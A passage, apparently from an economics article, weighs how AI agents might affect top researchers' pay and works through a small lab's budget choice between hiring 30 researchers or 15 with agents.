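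Pay for the best researchers would fall if AI agents acquired good judgment, which OpenAI's staff find they still lack. Spending on staff does not yet clearly show how agents affect pay. OpenAI's stock compensation kept rising in 2026 as agents improved, but its revenue also rose, and either the better agents or the higher revenue could explain the increase.

The small lab already faces this choice. Hiring 30 researchers at $500,000 each, without agents, would leave it $10 million for computing, again assuming that benefits and support staff add a third to payroll. Hiring 15 researchers and giving them agents at OpenAI's median rate would leave about $11 million. The smaller team would get more done only if agents at least doubled what each person can do.
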